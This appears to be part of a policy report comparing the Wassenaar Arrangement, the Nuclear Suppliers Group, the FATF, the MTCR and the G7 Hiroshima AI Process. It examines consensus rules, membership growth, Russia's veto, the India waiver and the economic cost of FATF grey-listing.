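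It is harder to explain why so many states joined a group that couldn't agree on a threat. Lipson considers several theories and concludes that none is enough by itself. American leadership and the hope of better access to Western technology both mattered. Bulgaria lobbied hard to get in after it was initially refused. Lipson also gives weight to reputation, since membership signaled that a former communist state had become a normal member of the international community. If he is right, a coalition can outlive its target by offering other benefits, but members who join for those benefits may not care much about the controls.

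### How the Arrangement works now

Governments propose changes to the control list, and an experts' group reviews them during the year. The plenary, usually held in December, approves those with unanimous support. This process used to lead to many changes in national law. The United States revised 28 entries in its national list after the December 2011 plenary (Federal Register, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2012) and 50 after the 2017 plenary (Federal Register, 2018). It published these revisions seven and ten months after the respective meetings.

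Members also report certain arms transfers to each other, along with sales and refusals of sensitive dual-use items to countries outside the group. Suppose Sweden refuses to let a firm sell a particular laser to a buyer in such a country, and reports the refusal. If Italy approves an essentially identical sale within three years, it must tell Sweden within 60 days, and preferably within 30. By then the laser may have gone. (Casey describes this as a duty to consult before approving the sale, which would be stricter, but Lipson's account of the 60-day limit fits the founding rules better.)

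Only half the members submitted data on dual-use goods for the first voluntary exchange in September 1996. Several had not yet passed the necessary laws, but did so soon afterwards. By March 1997 participation had improved substantially.

A small secretariat in Vienna, with a staff of about ten in Lipson's time, supports all this but does not set policy. In *General Debate Statement*, the secretariat's current head, Molnár (2026), calls the lists "not only a global standard but a public good", because any country can copy them. The Arrangement holds regular talks with 45 non-member countries and publishes 25 guidelines on matters such as how a company should check its own exports.

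### The attempt to list intrusion software

In December 2013 the members tried to control a kind of software that governments were using to spy on dissidents. Companies in Europe had sold programs that could secretly take over a phone or computer, and journalists and researchers had found traces of them on activists' devices in several authoritarian states.

The new text defined "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software also had to extract or alter data, or change the normal running of a program so that it would carry out instructions from outside. The members controlled the systems used to create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, because anyone who took an infected laptop abroad would then have been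 exporting it.

That last item caused most of the trouble. When a security researcher finds a flaw in a program, he often writes a short piece of code, called an exploit, to prove that an attacker could use the flaw. Many exploits meet the definition of intrusion software. If the researcher then explains his exploit to a company in another country so that the company can fix the flaw, he is arguably exporting technology for developing intrusion software. A spyware company might send a customer much the same information. The definition was based on what the code did, regardless of why somebody was sharing it.

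The EU began applying the controls at the end of 2014 without much protest. In May 2015 the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a stricter version, which would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada and presumed refusal for some products that used undisclosed flaws. The bureau received more than 250 comments, most of them hostile. Companies said they would need licences to talk to their own foreign staff about an attack in progress. According to Safekipedia's online encyclopedia entry *Wassenaar Arrangement*, critics also argued that the rules would make flaws harder to find and fix but would not affect sellers outside the group. The bureau dropped its draft, and in 2016 the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate the text.

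In December 2017, the members agreed on a revision that replaced the broad word "operation" with "command and control", which fits the equipment that a spyware operator uses. They also exempted technology that people share to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack. The United States brought its controls into effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision, with a licence exception for most legitimate security work.

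The members eventually agreed on a workable text, but they needed outside specialists to show them what they had got wrong, and every member, including Russia, had to consent to the correction. The text had to describe the purpose of an exchange as well as its content. A list entry for AI models could run into the same problem, because a model that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker.

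### What Russia blocks and what it lets through

Russia has vetoed new dual-use listings since 2022, the year it invaded Ukraine, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025). The Arrangement has no mechanism for expelling a member, as William Reinsch, a former Commerce Department official, points out in CSIS's *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!* (2023). He expected some other members to oppose expelling Russia anyway, so the group might lose three or four states instead of one.

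The blockage is only partial. The European Commission described the regimes' changes in 2024 as "restricted in number" because of Russia's behaviour, in the memorandum to its *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 8 September 2025. Members still changed a fair number of entries at the December 2025 plenary. For example, they dropped some underwater vision and lighting systems and clarified the entry for equipment that surveys the seabed. They also raised the energy density above which a rechargeable battery needs a licence, according to the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

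The pattern suggests that members can still tidy the list, and loosen it where ordinary products now meet an old threshold, but struggle to add important new technologies. According to Safekipedia's entry, the proposals that failed in 2022 and 2023 included a Spanish one to control advanced quantum computers, a Dutch one to control equipment for making very small chip features, and US ones to control certain AI chips and lasers.

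### Matching controls without Russia

The states that supported these proposals began writing them into national law instead. Lawyers and officials often call this "Wassenaar minus one". Spain acted in 2023, and Britain, France and Canada followed in the first half of 2024. The drafting was already largely done because, as SIPRI notes, members had proposed and discussed these items within Wassenaar.

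In September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security joined in by controlling exports of quantum computers and their components, some chipmaking equipment, the know-how for a new type of transistor, and certain metal 3D printers. American exporters now needed a licence to send these items almost anywhere. The bureau also created a licence exception, called Implemented Export Controls, which lets exporters send an item without an individual licence to countries the bureau lists as having equivalent controls on it. The bureau publishes this list as a table, item by item, and can add a country when its government passes a matching control.

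This gives governments a reason to adopt matching controls, which Wassenaar itself never did. A state that adopts the control can trade the controlled goods more easily with the United States, while a state that doesn't has to wait for American licences. The incentive is probably strongest for close allies with their own quantum or chip industry. It matters little to a government that buys few of these goods, or whose firms hope to sell them to customers the United States has refused.

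The EU had a harder problem, because most dual-use goods move between its members without a licence. A firm could avoid a Spanish control on quantum computers by shipping the machine to a neighbouring country and exporting it from there. EU law partly addresses this. When one member state notifies a national control, others can require a licence for the same item, though they don't have to. The Commission publishes the national lists together to make this easier, and Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports the latest compilation, from July 2026.

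In May 2024 the EU's ministers therefore committed to finding a way to put the blocked items into EU law (Export Compliance Daily's *EU pursuing new law to adopt Wassenaar controls vetoed by Russia* (2024)). The Commission may update the common list only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted, for instance as members of a regime, and Wassenaar had not agreed to control these items. A year later, all 27 states told the Commission that they had accepted extra commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". Covington's *The EU's strategic use of sanctions and export controls in 2026* (2026) explains that the Commission treated this declaration as enough. This is a generous reading of the law, particularly since Cyprus, one of the 27, does not belong to the Arrangement.

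The EU's new list took effect on 15 November 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. Britain added similar entries a month later, using the same "500" numbers to distinguish these items from those with full consensus.

The Commission used the method again for the chip and chipmaking entries in its September 2026 update. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from a customs software company, gives 20 November as the effective date, after a two-month period in which the Council and Parliament could object. The EU therefore took almost a year to turn the 2025 plenary's decisions into law, about as long as Britain, although the Commission had finished its text after nine months.

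These matching controls meet some of the tests of hardening but not others. National law backs them, and the American licence exception puts states that stay out at a mild disadvantage. But the states that adopt them have no regular meeting of their own, no chair, and no public agreement on reporting refusals. The controls also still depend on Wassenaar's experts to prepare the texts and on enough governments choosing to copy each one.

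### Whether the Arrangement is obsolete

Critics had started to dismiss Wassenaar before the workaround took shape. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, written soon after the American chip controls of October 2022, describes the arrangement as "widely seen as outdated and ineffectual" and notes that Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, all important to the chip industry, are not members. Reinsch adds that a group with one decision-making meeting a year would be too slow for new technology even if Russia cooperated. He prefers small groups of producers, one for each sector.

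However, most of what Western governments control still comes from the regimes' lists. The EEAS calls the two Wassenaar lists the basis of the EU's dual-use list and its military list. The blocked items are a small addition to lists that members built up over decades and that countries outside the group also use. Without the annual review, each government would have to maintain thousands of technical details by itself, and exporters would soon face different thresholds in different countries.

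Wassenaar has also kept its procedures running better than some similar regimes have. The MTCR held no plenary in 2025 because its members could not agree on a chair. Wassenaar met in Vienna on 3 and 4 December that year under a Japanese chair, and its members had already agreed on who would run each of its main bodies in 2026. Its plenaries had also resumed after the pandemic stopped them between 2019 and 2022. It scheduled the next one for December 2026 in Vienna, with South Korea as chair, to coincide with its thirtieth anniversary.

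The criticism that the Arrangement is obsolete is therefore mostly wrong for goods already on the list and mostly right for the newest ones. A jet engine part that members listed in 2005 still needs a licence in 42 countries. For quantum computers and AI chips, the important decisions are now made in Washington, Brussels and a handful of other capitals, and a member that hasn't adopted the same controls can sell these goods without breaking any Wassenaar rule. That gap will probably widen each year the veto lasts, because a growing share of what governments most want to control will be technology that did not exist in 2022.

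## How membership grows and what growth costs: the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The Wassenaar Arrangement admitted Russia, a former adversary, and has had to work around its veto since 2022. The Soviet Union also helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group during the Cold War, but its membership caused almost no trouble for about twenty years. The group's worst disputes came later, as it grew towards 48 members. Most of these disputes concerned India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

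### Seven suppliers in London

India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. The Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker?* (2026) reports that India made the plutonium in a Canadian research reactor that used American heavy water. Canada had supplied the reactor without safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

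The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, required its members to insist on safeguards when they sold reactors and similar equipment to states without nuclear weapons. But France, a major supplier, had not joined, and the rule did not cover know-how or dual-use goods. US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and his planning staff came up with the idea of a separate meeting of suppliers. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, a history based largely on British archives, explains that the State Department kept the group small to improve the chances of agreement. It invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany, and the seven governments met in London in 1975.

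The Soviet Union had its own reasons to attend. It had begun helping China's nuclear programme in 1955, stopped in 1961, and seen China test a bomb in 1964. A source quoted in Hibbs's *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2017) recalled that the two superpowers had agreed to keep their wider rivalry out of the group. Ford argues that even fierce rivals can share an interest in keeping other states from getting nuclear weapons. They are less likely to agree on controls for advanced chips or machine tools, which each wants for its own armed forces.

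The seven quickly agreed on most of the guidelines, and the IAEA published them in February 1978 as INFCIRC/254. By then the group had 15 members. The guidelines included a "trigger list" of items made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants. Selling any of these triggered a requirement for safeguards. The buyer's government also had to promise not to use the item for a nuclear explosion, to protect it physically, and to obtain the same promises from anyone it passed the item on to. It could not use a supplied plant to enrich uranium above 20% without the supplier's consent.

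The founders disagreed about how much of a buyer's nuclear program inspectors should see. Under the 1978 rules, a country that bought a reactor had to open it to inspection but could keep inspectors out of plants it had built itself. Canada, Britain and the United States wanted "full-scope" safeguards, which would require a buyer to accept inspection of all its nuclear activities. France refused because it considered a policy tied to the NPT discriminatory and did not want a CoCom for nuclear technology.

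### Thirteen years without a full meeting

The group held a full meeting in September 1977 and did not hold another until March 1991. France expected developing countries to accuse the suppliers of ganging up on them if the meetings continued. The Carter administration had become preoccupied with reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, and launched a separate international study of it. Joseph Nye, the official in charge, later told Stewart that this had in effect shelved the safeguards question.

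The pause left no meeting at which to propose adding inverters to the trigger list, which didn't cover them because they were dual-use items. Inverters control the frequency of an electric current. Lifts use ordinary ones, while the centrifuges that enrich uranium need high-frequency ones. British officials had signs as early as 1976 that Pakistan was trying to buy inverters, and in 1978 Britain decided to control them itself. It then approached five countries whose firms made inverters and six more whose firms might be able to. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978.

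Stewart thinks that regular meetings would probably have led to dual-use controls sooner, even without a deal on full-scope safeguards. This is plausible, but Britain had reasons to avoid the group. It worried that Moscow would exploit the matter to draw Pakistan closer, and it knew that France preferred informal approaches. A member may not want to share what it knows with a group that includes a rival.

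The group kept growing even while it was inactive. Twelve governments joined between February 1978 and August 1990, according to the list of members in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which reproduces the group's account of its own history. Because the group held no meetings in this period, these governments took on its export rules but little else.

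### The revival after Iraq

In 1991 the world learned that Iraq, a member of the NPT, had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. It had bought dual-use goods that the guidelines did not cover and used them to make equipment on the trigger list. The Netherlands invited the suppliers to The Hague that March. France was by then ready to accept full-scope safeguards, and it joined the NPT in August 1992. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group on dual-use goods, said that the suppliers had known about the problem before the Gulf War and that the war mainly gave them the political support to agree quickly.

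At its 1992 meeting in Warsaw, the group adopted a second set of guidelines with its own list of dual-use items, and the IAEA published both as Part 2 of INFCIRC/254. Members agreed to tell each other when they refused dual-use sales and to follow a no-undercut rule. They also made full-scope safeguards a condition of new trigger-list exports to any state that the NPT did not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state, and they planned to meet at least once a year.

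By the tests in the first section of this report, the group had hardened seventeen years after its first meeting. It did so without a secretariat or a general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna keeps the records, the United States runs the system for sharing information, and Germany hosts the website.

The new safeguards rule made exceptions for existing contracts and for items essential to the safety of existing reactors. Russia and China later relied on these exceptions for sales that most other members considered violations.

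### Why the group admitted more members

The table shows how the group grew, based on the dates in the IAEA circular. It counts Germany once after reunification.

| Date | Members | Some of those who had joined since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 7 | The founders |
| January 1978 | 15 | Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden |
| March 1991 | 26 | Australia, Ireland, Romania, Spain |
| December 1996 | 34 | Argentina, Brazil, New Zealand, South Africa, South Korea |
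| June 2005 | 45 | China, Kazakhstan, Turkey, Ukraine's neighbour Belarus |
| April 2013 | 48 | Iceland, Mexico, Serbia |

The main reason to admit a state is that it could supply items the group controls. In 1978 Britain considered which other countries might sell inverters to Pakistan. It thought Spain, China, South Korea, South Africa and Brazil could make them if they wished, but did not approach them. All five later joined the group. The first factor in the group's admission guidance is whether a candidate can supply listed items or lies on a route they pass through. A candidate should also apply the guidelines through its own law, belong to the NPT or an equivalent agreement, and support wider efforts against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. These are factors to consider, not requirements, and the existing members decide by consensus.

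The group admitted some governments mainly because of their political alignment. Its policy was to admit every member of the European Union, although an official from one reactor-exporting country told Hibbs that a few were "not real nuclear suppliers". Broader membership can also make the controls look more legitimate. Many developing countries regarded the group as a cartel, but that view became harder to defend once the group included states from every region and many net importers of nuclear equipment.

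Admitting one state can create pressure to admit others. In 1975 the founders considered inviting Australia because of its uranium, but decided that they would then have to invite South Africa, Niger and Gabon too.

New members also brought different priorities. The founders had created the group because they thought the NPT was not enough, but Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, which have no nuclear power stations and little nuclear industry to protect, treated the treaty as the basis of the whole system. This difference mattered when the United States asked the group to make an exception for a country outside the treaty.

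### The waiver for India

In 2005 the United States and India announced plans for civil nuclear cooperation. India had nuclear weapons, had never joined the NPT and did not accept full-scope safeguards, so the 1992 rule barred nearly all nuclear exports to it. The United States first considered criteria that India would have to meet. It later joined France and Russia in insisting on an exception for India alone; all three hoped to sell reactors there.

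The members approved the waiver by consensus in September 2008, after American pressure on several reluctant governments. It allows exports to Indian civil facilities under IAEA safeguards, and members must report the transfers they approve. In return, India had promised to separate its civil and military facilities, accept wider inspection of the civil ones and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. But the Carnegie Endowment (2008) noted that the 45 members could not agree publicly to stop trade automatically if India tested again, or to refuse to sell it technology useful for making weapons.

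The waiver brought more of India's civil programme under inspection, but did so by suspending the group's central rule for the country whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. American companies expected large orders, and Westinghouse negotiated the outlines of a deal for six reactors that may have been worth more than $20 billion. The governments were also pursuing a strategic partnership with India, and some American participants openly described the agreement as a way to offset China's growing power.

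The waiver's strongest supporters were three of the group's seven founders, and some of the strongest resistance came from governments that had joined later. The waiver therefore should not be blamed on the group's expansion.

Something similar may be happening with enrichment technology. In 2011, at American urging and after years of negotiation, the group tightened its rules on exporting this technology. The United States wanted buyers to accept the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access. South Africa, a member since 1995, objected to this (Pretorius 2013), and the final text allowed a regional inspection arrangement as an alternative. On 22 July 2026 the United States signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia that could eventually let the kingdom enrich uranium and does not require the Protocol. The Arms Control Association warns that the agreement weakens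 the credibility of a rule Washington had championed.

### China's reactors in Pakistan

China joined in May 2004. It told the group that it would keep supplying fuel for two reactors it had already sold to Pakistan, at Chashma, but it did not mention plans to sell more. Pakistan, like India, was outside the NPT and did not accept full-scope safeguards. Pakistani officials said in 2006 that China intended to sell more reactors but would announce the sales only after the American agreement with India had gone through.

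In 2010 China announced two more reactors for Chashma. It said the exception for existing contracts applied because an earlier agreement with Pakistan covered the reactors. The United States formally disputed this, and China never produced a contract to prove its claim. By 2017 the members had stopped actively pursuing the matter at their meetings, and China was building more reactors near Karachi.

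Russia used this argument before China did, to sell reactors to India in the 1990s under a 1988 agreement, and it also declined to show a commercial contract. In 2001 Russia sent fuel to two other Indian reactors under the safety exception. Nearly all the members thought these exports broke the guidelines, and Russia suspended the fuel supply in 2004. It resumed deliveries in 2006 with little opposition. By then the United States was seeking its own exception for India.

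China's sales to Pakistan are weaker evidence against admitting new members than they first appear, because China had traded with Pakistan before it joined and would presumably have continued from outside. Membership at least obliged China to justify the sales under the group's rules. But it also gave China a vote on any collective response, and the other members could no longer offer admission in exchange for restraint. They might have done better to ask for a full list of existing contracts before admitting China.

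### India's own application

The group began discussing Indian membership in 2011. India formally applied in May 2016, and Pakistan did the same a few days later. The Obama administration pressed hard for a decision before it left office and seems to have won over nearly all the reluctant governments, but not China. The plenary in Seoul that June ended without a decision.

China's negotiator, Wang Qun, said that NPT membership was one of five criteria the whole group had set, according to Business Standard's *China doesn't budge, no NSG for India*. The admission guidance lists it, but only as a factor to consider, and France belonged to the group for years before joining the treaty. China had other motives. By 2015 it was refusing to support India while the United States kept China out of the missile regime, the MTCR. Some participants and Indian diplomats thought China opposed India's membership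 mainly out of strategic rivalry, since joining would strengthen India's case for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council.

Under the consensus rule, the order of admission matters. If India had joined first, it could have kept Pakistan out indefinitely. Rafael Grossi, a former chair of the group, tried to solve this by getting India to agree in principle not to block Pakistan later. This removed one objection but did not change China's position.

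The group has admitted no country since Serbia in April 2013. The Wire pointed out that from 2017 the group repeated in its public statements that discussions on the membership applications "were continuing". India is still collecting promises of support, most recently from Slovakia in June 2026. The Australia Group, which does not include China, admitted India in 2018.

### The arithmetic of consensus

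A simple model shows why people expect large groups to get stuck. Suppose each of *n* members independently blocks a proposal with probability *p*. The proposal passes only if nobody blocks it, so its chance of passing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 2%, that chance is about 87% with 7 members, the size of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975. It falls to 71% with 17 members (CoCom at its largest), 43% with 42 (Wassenaar today) and 38% with 48 (the Nuclear Suppliers Group today).

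The model's assumption that members decide independently is wrong. Allies consult each other, and a small country that dislikes a proposal rarely wants to be the last one objecting. If 42 members acted as three blocs, each with a 2% chance of objecting, a proposal would pass 94% of the time. Governments also negotiate before they vote and usually revise or drop proposals that would fail. Between 2010 and 2013, when the group had 46 to 48 members, it reviewed its lists and agreed on 54 amendments. At the model's approval rate for a group that size, that would have taken about 140 proposals.

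Members also differ greatly in how likely they are to object. Suppose that 41 members accept everything and the last one blocks 57% of proposals. Then 43% of proposals pass, as before, but removing any of the 41 would not change that rate. If the last member always objects on some subject, nothing on that subject passes.

India's two requests illustrate this. The group approved the waiver with 45 members and failed to approve India's membership with 48. In the model, the three extra members lower the chance of success only from 40% to 38%. The important change was in China's position. Beijing had hinted that it might block the waiver but then let it through. By 2016 it was publicly committed to opposing Indian membership, and the American pressure that had swayed smaller countries could not sway China.

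The number of members still matters to some extent, because a larger and more varied group is more likely to include a determined opponent on any given subject. Admission is also very hard to reverse because, as Wolf and Weinstein point out in WorldECR (2022), the consensus rule lets a member veto its own removal. A group should therefore consider what disputes a candidate might have with other members in twenty years, as well as what it sells now.

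### What it costs to leave suppliers out

Excluding states also has drawbacks, since many non-members can now make items useful for a nuclear weapons programme. The European Leadership Network's *Reforming the London Club* (2023) acknowledges the drawbacks of both exclusion and growth. It also notes that tensions between members have already made it difficult to amend the guidelines and lists.

This argument for admission is strongest when the candidate makes a large share of an important good. Admitting a country that makes nothing on the list would add a veto without closing any gap in supply, unless listed goods pass through its ports.

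A government can also declare to the IAEA that it will follow the guidelines without joining the group. Israel did so in 2004, India and Pakistan in 2016, and Namibia, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates later. These adherents have no vote, so they cannot block the group's decisions. But nobody in the group checks whether they comply, and they have no right to see members' reports of refused sales, so an adherent could unknowingly make a sale that a member had refused.

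India's case for membership is weaker because it has already promised to apply the same rules, and the waiver lets it buy most of what it wants. Full membership would mainly give it status, information and a vote. The group might benefit from sharing information with India, but giving it a vote would be a permanent risk. A newer coalition that is still expanding, such as the American-led Pax Silica on AI supply chains, could share information about export refusals with governments that adopt its controls and reserve votes for the main producers.

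## How G7 initiatives gain or lack force: money laundering, missiles and AI principles

The G7, a yearly summit of seven large democracies, is even less formal than the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It has no founding treaty or permanent staff, but it has started several initiatives that now reach well beyond its members. Its governments announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 and created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering, at their Paris summit in 1989. In 2023 they launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code for AI developers.

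None of these initiatives rests on a treaty, but they differ greatly in force. A company that drops out of the Hiroshima process risks only no longer being listed on a webpage, while a negative assessment by the FATF can cost a country hundreds of millions of dollars in investment.

| | FATF | MTCR | Hiroshima AI Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 38 countries and territories, one of them suspended, and a wider network of over 200 | 35 countries | 66 countries and regions as supporters; 35 organisations that reported in 2026 |
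| What it asks for | Laws and supervision against money laundering | Licences for missiles, drones and their parts | Answers to a questionnaire |
| Who checks | Experts from other countries | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who acts on a failure | Banks and investors | Other members, if they choose | The OECD, which may remove a name from a webpage |

### How the FATF judges a country

The G7 governments founded the FATF together with the European Commission and eight other countries, including Australia, Spain and Switzerland. The FATF writes standards, called Recommendations, on matters such as how banks identify their customers, and keeps revising them. In June 2026, for example, it changed Recommendation 6 so that financial sanctions would not block humanitarian aid (FATF, 2026).

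Experts from other countries then evaluate how well each country meets the standards. They examine its laws and whether those laws work in practice, and the members discuss and adopt the report at a plenary. In October 2025 the FATF (2025) adopted reports on Belgium and Malaysia, the first two in a new round that puts more weight on results than earlier rounds did. Each country now gets a list of the most important improvements and three years to make them.

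A country with serious gaps that commits to an action plan goes on the "grey list". A country that doesn't cooperate can go on the "black list", which contains Iran, North Korea and Burma. The FATF asks other countries to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only to apply extra checks to business with Burma.

The lists change often. In February 2026 the FATF (2026) added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea to the grey list. In June it added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina and removed Algeria and Namibia, which had finished their plans and passed an inspection visit. In October it removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, and warned Vietnam about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026). The list had 20 countries a year earlier (Interfax, 2025), so these changes leave 18.

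### Wide reach with few votes

The FATF has avoided the choice that the Nuclear Suppliers Group faces between excluding a supplier and giving it a veto. It has 38 member countries and territories, and regional bodies for Africa, the Middle East, Asia and elsewhere apply its standards to everyone else. Countries in these regional bodies get a full evaluation, while states that follow the nuclear guidelines from outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group get no inspection.

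The drawback is that most of the countries the FATF judges have no vote in it. The FATF has tried to soften this by giving them more of a hearing, though still no vote. Jamaica and Nigeria took part in the June 2026 plenary as guests in their own right, and the chairs of the regional bodies now sit on a new consultative group.

The FATF has also suspended a member, which Wassenaar has no mechanism to do. It suspended Russia, a member since 2003, on 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia was the first country it had suspended, according to GRIP, a news site on financial regulation. The suspension still stood in June 2026.

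Russia remains part of the wider FATF network through the Eurasian regional body. In June 2024 its financial monitoring agency cited its presidency of that body as proof that it was still active, according to Report.az's *FATF maintains Russia's suspended membership status* (2024). Remaining in the network may have made Russia's suspension easier for its friends in the FATF to accept.

The FATF has not put Russia on its black list, however. Ukrinform's *Russia not added to FATF 'blacklist' again; membership remains suspended* describes one plenary at which the FATF only repeated its warning about attempts to evade the measures against Russia. The suspension therefore removed Russia's say in the FATF but did not send banks the signal that a listing does.

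### What a grey-listing costs

A grey-listing works mainly through correspondent banking, the system in which a small country's banks hold accounts at large foreign banks to make international payments. Suppose a bank in Kenya, which is on the grey list, uses an account at a New York bank to receive dollars for its customers. The listing does not forbid any transaction, but the New York bank now has to check those payments more carefully. If it earns little from the account, it may raise its fees or close the account. Investors can also use the list as a quick guide to risk and put their money elsewhere.

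*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold 2021), an IMF working paper, estimates the effect using quarterly data from 2000 to 2017. The initial sample had 89 countries, nearly all emerging or developing economies. There was enough data on 81 of them for the main estimate, and the FATF had grey-listed 28 of these.

A country with weak banking laws often has other problems that drive investors away. Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 variables that might capture such problems, far too many for an ordinary regression, so they used double-selection lasso. Lasso is a form of regression that penalises large coefficients, setting most of them to zero and leaving only the most useful variables. They ran it once to find the variables that predict capital inflows and again to find those that predict a grey-listing. They then put both sets into an ordinary regression, along with a marker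 for the quarters around a listing.

They found that inflows fell by 7.6% of quarterly GDP, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6% to 10.5%. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each accounted for roughly a third of the fall. A country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, would lose about $1.9 billion of inflows per quarter around the time of the listing. One in four of the emerging economies in the data had a larger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis.

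This figure is probably too high. Grey-listings made up only about 0.7% of the observations, and the estimate falls to 4.8% when the marker covers one quarter on each side of the announcement. A wider window is more likely to include other bad news.

Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, found a smaller fall of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter for the same country. They also compared flows just before and just after the publication date and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The two studies don't measure quite the same thing, because Lagarda and Verastegui tried to exclude what banks had already done during the evaluation in anticipation. The full cost of being judged deficient is therefore probably somewhat higher than their figure.

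Earlier research was less clear. One study of 38 tax havens found little effect on their share of offshore banking. Another, using records from the SWIFT payment network, found that grey-listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments but sent about as many as before. Overall, the evidence supports a moderate loss of incoming money, though its size is uncertain.

### The complaint that listing hits weak states hardest

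Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that the harm falls mostly on emerging and developing economies, particularly those most open to trade and foreign capital. Leaving the list reverses only 40–70% of the harm, probably because a bank that has closed an account has to pay to set it up again. Lagarda and Verastegui also cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance with real economic costs. De Koker and colleagues found that grey-listed countries also receive less development aid and multilateral lending.

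The FATF does, however, evaluate its own members and sometimes lists them. South Africa, a member, was on the grey list until October 2025. But a year later, none of the 18 jurisdictions on the list was a member in its own right. Even if every evaluation were fair, the penalty would be uneven, because a large bank can give up business in a small economy far more easily than in Germany.

These studies also do not show that the lists reduce crime. Lagarda and Verastegui say that they measured pressure on countries to comply, not how much money criminals launder. A government might pass the required laws, get off the list and still catch few launderers. The FATF's new emphasis on results is meant to address this, but the first countries have only just gone through the new evaluations.

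### Missiles: a rule that Washington reread

Ford links the MTCR's creation to a thaw in the Cold War. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating the elimination of their intermediate-range missiles, and the G7 governments saw an opportunity to limit the spread of nuclear-capable missiles to other states.

The regime divides its list into two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for at least 300 km, along with major subsystems such as rocket stages. Members apply a strong presumption against exporting these items, whatever their intended use, and have agreed never to export the factories that make them. Category II covers lesser systems, parts, materials and test equipment, many of them dual-use. Members license these case by case.

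The MTCR grew from seven members to 35 without any outside party to punish states that stayed away. Russia, Brazil and South Africa joined in 1995 and South Korea in 2001. India became the latest member in June 2016, within days of failing to get into the Nuclear Suppliers Group at its Seoul meeting. China is not in the MTCR, so it had no vote on India's admission.

Large military drones caused the most trouble. An American Reaper can carry more than 1,000 kg for more than 1,000 km, which puts it in Category I alongside ballistic missiles, even though it flies slowly and returns to base. The presumption of refusal made it hard for the United States to sell such drones even to friendly governments. China could sell to some of the same customers without this constraint, and it supplied armed drones to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Iraq.

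The United States asked the other members to relax the rule for slower drones but could not get consensus. In July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 km/h, including the Reaper, as Category II items. In January 2025 the Biden administration gave officials more discretion to approve Category I exports to close partners. That September the second Trump administration went further, deciding to review sales of large drones much as it reviews sales of crewed aircraft.

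The list still put these drones in Category I, but Washington could read it differently because each member decides its own licences. There is a reasonable case for the new reading, since a slow propeller drone is a poor way to deliver a nuclear warhead and American refusals had sent some buyers to China. Ford, who thinks the regime is ill-suited to an age of rivalry between great powers, wants controls to depend more on where an item is going and less on its type.

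However, other members can now reinterpret the rules for products they want to sell, much as Russia and China stretched the nuclear group's exceptions. Nobody outside the governments had much reason to hold the United States to the old interpretation. The firms most affected, the drone makers, wanted more sales.

### What the Hiroshima AI Process asks for

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, after ChatGPT and similar systems spread around the world. By the end of that year it had produced guiding principles for everyone who makes or uses advanced AI, and a code of conduct for developers. The code recommends eleven actions, such as finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly on what a system can and can't do, and helping users recognise AI-generated content.

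A "Friends Group" of governments that support the process started in May 2024 with about 49 countries and regions, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. By October 2025 it had 57 countries and one region, according to the *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. By March 2026 the total was 66.

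This growth is faster than that of any export control regime, but joining requires almost nothing of governments. They do not have to pass a law, submit to an evaluation or refuse anything to anyone. The action plan of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) consists of voluntary workshops, training courses and websites.

The part that most resembles the FATF is a public reporting system, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, opened in February 2025. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed its first 24 reports in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. The questionnaire had 39 questions on subjects such as risk assessment, security, corporate governance and safety research, and the reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Most answers were general, and companies often didn't separate what they already did from what they planned.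 For example, a developer might write that it pays testers to attack its models but not how often the attacks succeed.

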